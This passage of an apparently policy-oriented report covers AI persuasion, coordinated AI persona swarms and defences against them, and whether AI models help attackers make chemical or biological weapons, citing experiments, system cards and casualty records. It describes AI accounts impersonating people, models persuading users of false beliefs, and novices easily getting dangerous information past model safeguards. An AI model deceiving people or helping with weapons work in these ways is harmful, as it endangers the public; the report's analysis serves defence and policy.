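Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36-42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore gain most by talking to voters shortly before they vote. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

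The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a voter who gets an unexpected political message can ignore it. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people who would not choose such a conversation may react differently, and that 14 minutes of sustained attention, the median in their political experiments, is hard to get outside a paid survey.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that AI persuasion would cost $48-74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. But conventional campaigns were much easier to expand. In their experiments with 10,417 participants, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by human campaigners. The chatbots used older models and followed instructions based on door-to-door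 canvassing, a style that did worse than a plain instruction to persuade in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. These choices may partly explain the difference from the 2026 results.

Reach can easily outweigh persuasiveness. The 2025 results imply that reading a message by GPT-4o moved people by about seven points and talking to it by about ten. A message that two million people read would therefore have a larger total effect than conversations with one million. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while no message is likely to be a hundred times as persuasive as another. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Nyhan and colleagues, likewise predicts that durable mass persuasion will stay difficult, but with larger effects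 where AI lets groups with few resources produce propaganda, or where governments build their preferred account of events into the models.

### Personas that work together

The attention bottleneck would matter less if AI could make false content look popular. Schroeder and colleagues warn of malicious swarms, which are groups of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a common goal. Each account keeps its identity and memory over time, and the accounts vary what they post. They adapt to people's reactions, work across several platforms and need little supervision. By liking and repeating each other's posts, they could get a platform's ranking system to show those posts to more people.

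A swarm would also exploit the sensible habit of trusting a claim more when several people make it. Suppose ten people judge a claim independently, and each is right 60% of the time. If true and false claims are equally common and all ten call this one true, there is about a 98% chance that it is. If a single operator runs all ten accounts, their agreement should count as at most one opinion, but a reader cannot see that the accounts share an operator.

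Most of the harms Schroeder and colleagues describe are conditional predictions, and there is still little field evidence. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, treats swarms as a plausible near-future development and calls their full capabilities "emerging rather than entrenched". It also notes that researchers still need observable signs for recognising a swarm.

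Parts of the idea are already in use. In 2023, Simon and colleagues set aside the possibility that chatbots would befriend people online and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with the public. Schroeder and colleagues also point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed at the programs that collect training data for AI models. If the tactic works, people could get false stories from a chatbot they trust, without the network having to attract them to its websites.

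Defenders could run AI swarms of their own, but Schroeder and colleagues doubt the contest would be even, because outrage spreads more easily than careful argument and honest organisations cannot impersonate people.

### Which defences still work as AI improves?

Platforms have traditionally found fake accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence, such as hundreds of accounts posting the same text within a minute. AI personas can vary their wording and timing. A stricter detector would catch more of them, but also more real people, because supporters of a genuine protest also post similar things at the same moment. Schroeder and colleagues expect an endless contest between detection and evasion, and want detectors mainly to make manipulation more expensive. They prefer detecting coordination to judging whether posts are true, so that no company or government has to decide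 what is true.

Provenance labels record where content came from. A camera can attach a digitally signed record to a photograph, and the developer of a closed model can watermark everything it produces with a hidden pattern that software can recognise. But someone who runs an open-weight model can remove the watermarking code, or retrain the model if the pattern comes from its weights. A screenshot of a signed photograph also lacks the signed record. Labels are therefore better at proving that real content is genuine than at exposing fakes. A newspaper can sign its footage, but people may dismiss a real video from a witness whose phone is too old to sign it.

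Politicians can exploit such doubts by calling real evidence fake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. Simon and colleagues note that the tactic does not depend on AI, since Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* recording years before current models existed.

Even an accurate label may not protect readers from being persuaded. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot introduced itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI, and this made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded them.

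Crowd-sourced notes deal with the content itself. On X, users can propose a correction to a post, and the platform shows it publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This rule makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, but agreement takes time, and the most divisive claims may never get a note. If half of a post's remaining audience sees it every six hours, a note that appears after 12 hours comes too late for three-quarters of the audience. AI can help volunteers check claims faster, but it cannot make opposing raters agree on a note. A swarm could also join as raters, though it would need believable accounts on both sides of an argument.

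Account verification is the nearest thing to a checkpoint against AI disinformation. If every account had to belong to a real person, running a thousand personas would mean recruiting people or stealing their accounts, however good the AI was. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity among the most promising measures, but they note that millions of people online have no identity documents and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. A platform could let verified users post under another name, or it could charge a small fee. At $1 a month, a thousand accounts would cost $12,000 a year, which might deter someone selling fake followers but not a government. Verification also wouldn't stop politicians from spreading falsehoods under their own names.

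Platforms have little reason to adopt these defences, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising. Schroeder and colleagues suggest excluding platforms that neglect their duties from advertising markets or app stores. They also warn that a government could use such rules to punish platforms it dislikes.

### Teaching people to be suspicious

Media literacy programmes teach people to recognise manipulation, and sometimes warn them before they encounter it. They risk making people more suspicious of everything. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news.

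*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, some of whom were warned about AI as a source before reading a misleading AI-generated article. The warning lowered their general trust in information from AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's claims afterwards reduced that influence, but only the warning and correction together eliminated it.

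Because false news is rare, making people more suspicious of all news can lead them to reject more true stories than false ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 stories are false, and a campaign persuades people to reject an extra 10% of the false stories and an extra 2% of the true ones. They would then reject two more false stories and about 20 more true ones.

### Can AI talk people out of false beliefs?

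AI can also supply detailed corrections. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The participants described their evidence, and the model answered it point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues have since extended the method in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

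Most participants in the original study still believed the theory afterwards. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that they still had the needs that drew them to it. Like propaganda, the method also struggles to reach people, since a committed believer has to agree to the conversation.

Ordinary chatbots might solve that problem, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, sometimes about politics. But the same technique can also spread false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, and their own results suggest that the audience would not notice the false claims. Whether these conversations correct more false beliefs than they create therefore depends mainly on the developers who train the models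 and the people who instruct them.

### Why frequent incidents teach so little

Although disinformation appears every day, defenders can rarely learn from it as quickly as banks learn from fraud, because they cannot measure the harm it does. A voter who changes her mind may have seen a fake video and lost her job in the same month, so defenders cannot tell whether the video influenced her.

Suppose a campaign of AI personas changes the vote of one person in 500, enough to decide a very close election. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, fifteen times the effect. Even a perfect experiment would need nearly a million voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Nobody can run that experiment on a hostile government's campaign, because the attacker decides who sees it.

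Governments that can't measure the harm from disinformation can easily do too little or too much about it. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. It remains unclear how many votes the campaign changed. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers may even want defenders to expose them, because the news that an election was manipulated can damage trust as much as the manipulation.

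One proposal is for a network of universities, charities and international bodies to collect evidence of influence campaigns in a standard form and publish verified reports. Platforms would have to give independent researchers access to data while protecting users' privacy. The network could then establish who ran a campaign and how many people saw it. Estimating how many of them changed their minds would still be difficult, so defenders may have to judge their progress mostly by how few people a campaign reaches and how much it costs to run.

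## Is the harm from chemical weapons limited enough to absorb?

Doctors can count the victims of a chemical attack, which nobody can do for disinformation. People who breathe in a nerve agent usually fall ill within minutes. The number of victims also has a ceiling. If an attacker releases a quantity Q, and d is the smallest amount that harms one person, the number of people harmed is at most

Q/d.

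Real attacks fall far short of this ceiling, because most of the agent never reaches anyone. But the formula shows why the harm is bounded, since doubling the quantity only doubles the ceiling. The agent also does not multiply after its release, whereas a contagious germ can spread from each victim to others.

Time also tends to help the defenders. People can leave the area, police can close it, and crews can clean up whatever has not dispersed or broken down. Mustard gas is one exception, because its burns can take hours to appear, but even then the authorities normally know within a day that something has happened and where.

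### How much harm have chemical releases done?

How high the ceiling is depends mostly on who releases the chemical:

| Release | Responsible | Deaths | Injured or ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo, a cult | 8 | About 660 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 13 | 6,226 reports to police |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Iraqi government | About 3,200 to 5,000 | About 7,000 to 10,000 |
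| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | Syrian government, according to most outside investigations | Several hundred to over 1,400 | Several thousand |
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | Industrial accident | Several thousand at first; some later estimates exceed 15,000 | Nearly 200,000 by early estimates, over 500,000 by later official ones |

The figures for the two Japanese attacks, both with the nerve agent sarin, come from *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. Other counts are one lower for each attack. One of the Matsumoto victims died in 2008, after fourteen years in a coma.

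Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga school and became a doomsday cult with money, trained scientists and years to prepare. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes by interviewing its former leaders and exchanging letters with them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the study. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a summary of the study, he concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones, because a trained chemist can follow known instructions, while growing bacteria takes hands-on experience.

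The cult's own organisation held it back, because senior members ran the weapons projects themselves and exaggerated their progress to please the leader, Shoko Asahara. Danzig's team called the Japanese police "remarkably lax", but found that even occasional police action led the cult to shelve its programmes several times. Investigators may therefore delay a group like this long before they have enough evidence to arrest anyone.

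Most of the people who sought help in Tokyo were not badly hurt. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, counts 12 deaths, 54 severe injuries and 980 moderate ones among more than 5,000 people. Hospitals had to examine every patient to find the severely injured, who were about one in a hundred.

Governments have killed far more people with chemical weapons. Iraq's attack on Halabja killed roughly 250 to 400 times as many as the one in Tokyo. Iraq had factories to make the weapons and an air force to deliver them, and the town's residents had no protective equipment and very little medical care.

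In Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, hospitals supported by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières received about 3,600 patients within three hours, and 355 of them died. That is about 10%, compared with roughly 0.2% in Tokyo. The victims in Ghouta probably received larger doses, and they also lived under siege, with hospitals short of staff and medicine. We cannot tell from these figures how much each factor mattered.

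In the Bhopal disaster, toxic gas escaped at night from a pesticide plant, with no weapon involved. The plant stored a large quantity of the chemical beside crowded neighbourhoods, and several of its safety systems were out of service. Doctors did not know what their patients had inhaled or how to treat it. The amount in the tank limited the harm, but that limit was very high.

### What does AI add?

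The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons was about designing new molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how Fabio Urbina and colleagues turned a thought experiment into a computational demonstration. Urbina's company used AI to search for new medicines, and its software normally avoided toxic molecules. The researchers made it favour them instead. Within six hours, it had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons, according to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*.

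The researchers made none of these molecules. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and a molecule predicted to be deadly may be unstable or impractical to produce. If one prediction in a hundred led to a usable weapon and a skilled chemist needed a month to test each, finding a weapon would take more than eight years on average. A list ten times as long would not shorten the search. Von Csefalvay (2022) objected in *A different shade of grey* that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents without AI. A terrorist has little reason to look for a new one, although a government that wanted to avoid detection might.

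Help with known weapons is therefore the more immediate concern, and chatbots can supply a great deal of chemical knowledge. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, testers asked models more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory techniques. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48%. The best models scored higher, though their lead was smaller than in biology.

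Answering questions is different from producing a weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as major obstacles for novices. A rough calculation shows how much these obstacles can matter. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of working out a sound plan, and then a 30% chance of succeeding at each of three further steps: getting the materials, making the agent and delivering it. Its overall chance of success is

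0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.5%.

If AI guarantees a sound plan, the group's chance of success rises to 2.7%. The group is then five times as likely to succeed but will still almost certainly fail. If AI also coaches its members through the laboratory work and doubles their chance of making the agent, the overall chance reaches 5.4%.

It is less clear whether AI can give that second kind of help. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, in the institute's internal studies, novices with AI help could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Its example is a plan for recreating a virus, so the result may not apply to toxic chemicals, which can injure or kill a novice who makes a mistake.

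Developers have published little about chemical weapons in particular. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming for Claude Opus 5, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), released in July. The company relied on monitoring and on classifiers that block chemical weapons content with no legitimate use. As a precaution, it treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

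In September, Anthropic reported that three chemistry experts had tested the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1. Two rated its help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it zero, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. But it criticises the company for relying on so few experts and for disclosing no independent check.

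The model's mistakes may be better evidence about production than the ratings are. Across the chemical and biological tests, reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures for yield and dose that were guesses. The model also began with optimistic plans and revised them only when someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to object caught more of the errors, while others kept working from them. For now, the model is therefore more useful to a trained chemist than to a novice. That may change, because developers are trying to fix the same faults for ordinary scientists.

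### Can governments keep attackers from getting the materials?

In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that cheap open models have made it impossible to detect when someone uses AI to help make a chemical weapon. But the attacker still needs physical ingredients, however good the model is, and access to those can be checked no matter who trained it.

The main international law is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and which almost every country has joined. Members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and they must declare factories that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

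This probably did more than any other measure to reduce the worst harm chemical weapons could do, because the worst attacks came from governments with large arsenals. But it depends on governments declaring their stockpiles honestly. Syria joined the convention weeks after the attack on Ghouta and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks. AI would have made little difference, since Syria already had its own experts.

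Inspections also do little against a small secret laboratory, because inspectors visit declared sites. Controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make weapons, are more useful against such a laboratory. Governments license exports of the most sensitive precursors and can require sellers to know their customers. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every country to have effective laws against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in private hands.

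Many precursors have ordinary uses in making medicines, plastics or pesticides, so banning them would be very costly. Much depends on sellers noticing and reporting orders that make no sense for the customer. The police then need time to follow up, but they usually have longer than a bank has to stop a payment, because making a weapon takes longer than moving money. The repeated interruptions to Aum's work suggest that even an inconclusive visit can be worthwhile.

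AI could strengthen this checkpoint. Pan and Cheng suggest using it to flag controlled goods, investigate buyers and search transaction records for anomalies. They also point out that private companies have little incentive to build such tools. They propose taxing AI developers according to the risk their models create, with credits for those that help prevent proliferation. Such a tax would require a reliable measure of that risk, and Anthropic's three experts disagreed too widely to provide one.

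### Can hospitals cope with an attack that succeeds?

Detectors could warn people before they feel ill, but because attacks are rare, most alarms would be false. If a country put a detector in each of 1,000 stations and each detector gave one false alarm a year, the country would have nearly three false alarms a day and might go decades without a real one. Operators would soon hesitate to evacuate a station, so the first reliable warning may still be many people with the same symptoms.

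Doctors often have to begin treatment before anyone identifies the chemical. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* describes medical staff who waited six hours for confirmation that their patients had inhaled sarin. Some of the staff fell ill too, and six received atropine, a standard drug for nerve agent poisoning. *Vulnerability of populations and the urban health care systems* reports that 23% of healthcare workers became ill after the Tokyo attack because patients carried the agent in with them. An unprepared hospital can therefore lose staff when it most needs them.

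Much of the remedy is simple. British emergency guidance tells people to move away, take off their outer clothing and remove the substance from their skin at once, without waiting for a specialist team. A decontamination unit that washed 100 people an hour would need 55 hours for a crowd of 5,500. Larger units are still necessary for people who cannot help themselves, and planners can use exercises to estimate how many units they need, as *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data* does.

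Antidotes exist for nerve agents, but they work only if they are given quickly, so the United States keeps them in more than 1,300 places around the country. No comparable drug exists for chlorine or mustard gas. Doctors can give oxygen, help patients breathe and treat their burns, but patients may occupy intensive care beds for weeks. Better treatment for burns and damaged lungs would also help victims of ordinary accidents, which makes its cost easier to justify.

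None of these measures becomes less effective when the attacker has a better chatbot, but they can run out. A city with enough antidote for 500 severe cases could treat nine times as many severe cases as Tokyo had, but would run out at ten times as many.

### Where the bound weakens

New agents could get past defences that rely on lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical made as a weapon, including one that nobody has invented yet. But sellers, customs officers and detectors mostly check for known chemicals. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent missing from the convention's lists. The following year, members agreed to add these agents. If AI makes it easier to design new agents, the lists could fall behind more often.

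The toxicity-prediction software that Urbina and colleagues demonstrated might help by flagging a dangerous order even if the molecule has no name. It would also flag many legitimate drugs and pesticides. A person would have to review those orders, and the laboratories that order unusual molecules are often doing new research. An unfamiliar agent could also slow diagnosis, but it still could not spread by itself.

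The bound limits the harm from each release, but not the total harm from repeated attacks. Suppose an attack like the one in Tokyo would normally happen once every 30 years, but AI makes it happen every year. Over 30 years, deaths would rise from 13 to 390 and injuries from about 6,000 to nearly 190,000. Deaths would still be far fewer than at Halabja, but people might stop using public transport long before then, and hospitals would have less time to replace their supplies between attacks.

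So far there is no sign of such a rise. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that, after Aum's attacks, prominent Americans predicted a terrorist attack with mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack happened. In 2014, *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents* judged that terrorists' attempts to use chemicals had spread fear but met with "limited success". This record is a reason to doubt confident predictions, but a long period without a rare event is weak evidence about its likelihood, and most of the record predates capable AI.

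Attacks on chemical plants could raise the maximum harm, because a plant may hold far more toxic material than a small group could make. The attacker also would not need to know how to produce it. AI-assisted hacking adds to this risk, since many plants use old control systems that are slow to patch. In the United States, the main federal programme for protecting high-risk chemical sites from terrorists lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it.

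The most dependable defence is to keep less of the dangerous material. Washington's main wastewater plant stopped using chlorine gas soon after the September 2001 attacks and switched to a safer disinfectant. This reduced the maximum harm that an accident or attack there could cause, and improvements in AI cannot reverse that. A factory that needs a toxic chemical can store less of it, install safety devices that work without a computer, and tell local hospitals what is on the site.

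### Does bounded mean acceptable?

A country can absorb an attack on the scale of Tokyo's, in the sense that it can survive, care for the injured and learn from its mistakes. Japan continued to allow cars even though more than 10,000 people died on its roads in 1995. But people do not judge risks by deaths alone. They expect a government to try harder to prevent murder than accidents, and they may reasonably refuse to accept a few dozen murders a year in exchange for less restricted AI.

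The casualty figures also leave out how long the harm lasts. A charity that supports the victims of Aum's attacks has given them yearly health checks, and a ten-year study that began five years after the Tokyo attack found lasting effects. Compensation cannot restore a survivor's damaged lungs or eyes the way a refund restores a bank customer's money.

Whether society should accept the risk also depends on what it would gain by doing so. Blocking requests whose only purpose is to make a chemical weapon barely affects ordinary users, so even a modest reduction in risk justifies it. Removing chemistry from a model's training would be much harder to justify, for the same reason as removing virology. If a small group attacks, precursor controls and prepared hospitals can probably keep the harm from any one release small enough for the country to recover. They offer much less protection against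 a government with a secret arsenal, or to people who live beside a badly run plant.

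## Why are biological weapons the hardest case?

A toxic chemical cannot make more of itself, so the amount released limits the harm. Some biological weapons have no such limit, because the germs multiply inside their victims and spread to other people. Suppose an attack infects C people directly, and each infected person infects R others on average. The total number of infections is

C × (1 + R + R² + …).

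If R is below 1, this adds up to C/(1 − R). At R = 0, nobody passes the disease on and the total is C. At R = 0.9, the total is ten times C, so the harm is still limited by how many people the attacker reached. At R = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the outbreak ends only when enough people are immune or have changed their behaviour, for example by staying at home.

### Why delay favours the attacker

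With a contagious disease, the speed of the response matters more than the size of the release. Suppose infections double every week, starting from 100. After ten weeks there are about 100,000, and after 20 weeks about 100 million. Defenders who stop the spread in week 10 instead of week 20 prevent 99.9% of the infections. An attacker who infects ten times as many people at the start reaches any given number of infections only about three weeks sooner. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or cautious, but they can grow much like this in the early weeks.

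Defenders lose time at every stage. People can carry an infection for days before they feel ill, and their first symptoms may look like flu. Once doctors notice something unusual, scientists have to identify the germ, develop a vaccine or drug and test it. A programmer can copy a patch to a billion computers for almost nothing, but manufacturers have to make every dose of a vaccine and health workers have to deliver it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper that argues against spreading AI freely where it favours attackers, makes its case about biology largely on the grounds that germs copy themselves and countermeasures are slow.

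*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that a pandemic could be worse than COVID-19, for which vaccines arrived in record time. HIV, for example, can spread for years before its carriers fall seriously ill. The paper also argues that defenders need to understand biology more deeply than attackers do, because living things are hard to repair.

Defenders may never learn who carried out a biological attack, or even that one took place. In 1984, members of a religious cult contaminated restaurant food in an Oregon town with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the attack came to light only a year later, when the cult's leader accused some of his own followers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts an older case, a British commander's plot in 1763 to spread smallpox among Native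 Americans. Nobody knows how many of the deaths that followed were due to the plot rather than natural outbreaks.

Investigators have better tools now, but they can still struggle to identify who carried out a biological attack. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear punishment. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, the FBI took more than eight years to close the case. Its suspect, a scientist at an army laboratory, had died before facing trial. An expert panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

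### Germs that do not spread between people

Anthrax almost never passes from one person to another, so it is closer to the chemical case. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people but did not start an epidemic. Doctors can also prevent many deaths with antibiotics if they know early enough whom to treat.

The comparison with chemicals is imperfect, because anthrax victims usually take days to fall ill and may have scattered by then. A very small amount can also infect someone, so the worst attacks may harm many people. An outbreak is also easier to explain away than a cloud of gas. The Soviet government blamed the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

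The hardest case is therefore a contagious disease for which no vaccine or treatment is ready. For other biological weapons, hospitals and stockpiles can limit the harm much as they do after a chemical attack.

### How strong is the finding that offence is favoured?

Bengio and colleagues state in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity. They rely on one study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2025. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the five differences it describes between attackers and defenders:

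- Germs spread faster than people can develop and distribute countermeasures.
- Making a dangerous germ might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defences cost billions.
- An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while a single failure by the defenders could be catastrophic.
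- Defenders have more money, better equipment and open access to science.

Only the last of the five arguments favours defenders, and it may weaken as biotechnology becomes cheaper. But the list isn't based on a measurement of the overall balance, and the four-to-one count means little by itself, since one large advantage could outweigh four small ones.

The argument about speed is very strong for contagious diseases but much weaker for biological weapons that don't spread from person to person. The argument about cost compares one successful attack with the protection of a whole population, but attackers also pay for their failed attempts. If an attempt costs $500,000 and only one in a hundred succeeds, each success costs $50 million. Much of the spending on defence also protects people from natural disease. Attackers can try again, but each attempt gives the police another chance to notice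 them, as happened with Aum Shinrikyo.

The blogger aghuff argues in *The Defender's Advantage* that synthetic biology can favour defenders, because attackers have to work in secret while well-funded defenders can use the same technology openly and faster. This is plausible, but the advantage depends on governments continuing to pay for defences through decades without an attack. The RAND study is not mainly about AI either, so it supports the claim that biology is a dangerous area but doesn't show how much AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders.

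### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about failed experiments in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. That summer, researchers tested whether models this good at answering questions could also help beginners do the laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic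 sequence. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with a virus that is not known to cause disease, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

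Hong and colleagues had designed their trial around expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that these models did not make the work easy for beginners, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

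After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. The people with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without AI. These findings suggest a modest benefit, but the pooled analysis deserves less weight than one planned before the trial.

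The upper figure of 2.62 applies to novices with mid-2025 models and four hours of training in how to use them, so it is not a limit on what AI can do. The trial did not test people who already had some skill. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and these steps could make real success rates much lower.

### What happens in tests at a computer?

AI helped beginners far more on tasks that required no lab work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

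The models often did better alone than with a person using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about problems in experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. Even if the models stopped improving, beginners could therefore gain a lot from learning to use them better.

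No comparable published laboratory trial seems to have used 2026 models. In the AI Security Institute's internal studies, novices with AI help succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, which suggests that the effect may be larger than in the 2025 trial. But outsiders cannot examine internal results as closely as those of a published experiment.

### What developers concluded

Companies have to decide on safeguards before better evidence is available. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra protections in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's 2026 judgements about Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covered both chemical and biological weapons.

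Developers made these decisions under uncertainty, so the decisions are poor evidence of how much the models help. A company that sees a 5% chance of dangerous uplift might reasonably adopt the same safeguards as one that sees a 90% chance. The decisions do show that developers now consider the risk likely enough to act on.

### Would anyone be able to do the laboratory work?

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives an example with seven steps. If each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%. As with chemical weapons, help with planning alone hardly changes those odds.

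The same multiplication could work in an attacker's favour if AI helps with every step. If the chance of success at each step rises from 50% to 70%, a 1.4-fold improvement, the chance of completing all seven steps rises from 0.8% to 8%. The 2025 trial showed no sign of this compounding, since the estimated benefit for the three core tasks together was only 1.3-fold. But the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to give much evidence either way.

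The trial also gives some reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is the whole explanation. Growing cells takes careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. The models were least useful where they gave bad advice, such as incorrect genetic sequences. RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, later analysed the participants' conversations and also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Developers can correct bad advice in the next model, but beginners would still need practice to develop manual skill.

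Equipment is another obstacle. The trial's participants had a laboratory and a stock of materials, while a real attacker would have to obtain both without arousing suspicion. But some tools are now cheap enough for hobbyists, and a group with money or a member who works in a laboratory may already have access. AI cannot supply the equipment, so this obstacle will probably last longer than a lack of knowledge.

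Such a group is also more likely to include someone with training. A biologist who can already do the bench work might gain more from an AI model than a novice, because she can spot its mistakes and ask better questions. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate about whether AI mainly helps experts or beginners. If it mainly helps experts, a trial of undergraduates doesn't test the people who would gain the most.

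### What past programmes show

The historical record mostly supports the sceptics. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but killed nobody with biological weapons. The Oregon cult made hundreds of people ill with a common germ and killed none of them. The Soviet Union did build biological weapons, but its secret programme employed tens of thousands of people over many years.

Those failures had several causes, and AI might remove some of them. A model could catch technical errors that an isolated group would miss, though it would help less with bad management like Aum's. The Soviet programme is a poor guide to the minimum effort required, because it was preparing weapons for a large war. Much of modern biotechnology also did not exist when these groups were working. However, all of these programmes had people with more training than the novices in the 2025 trial.

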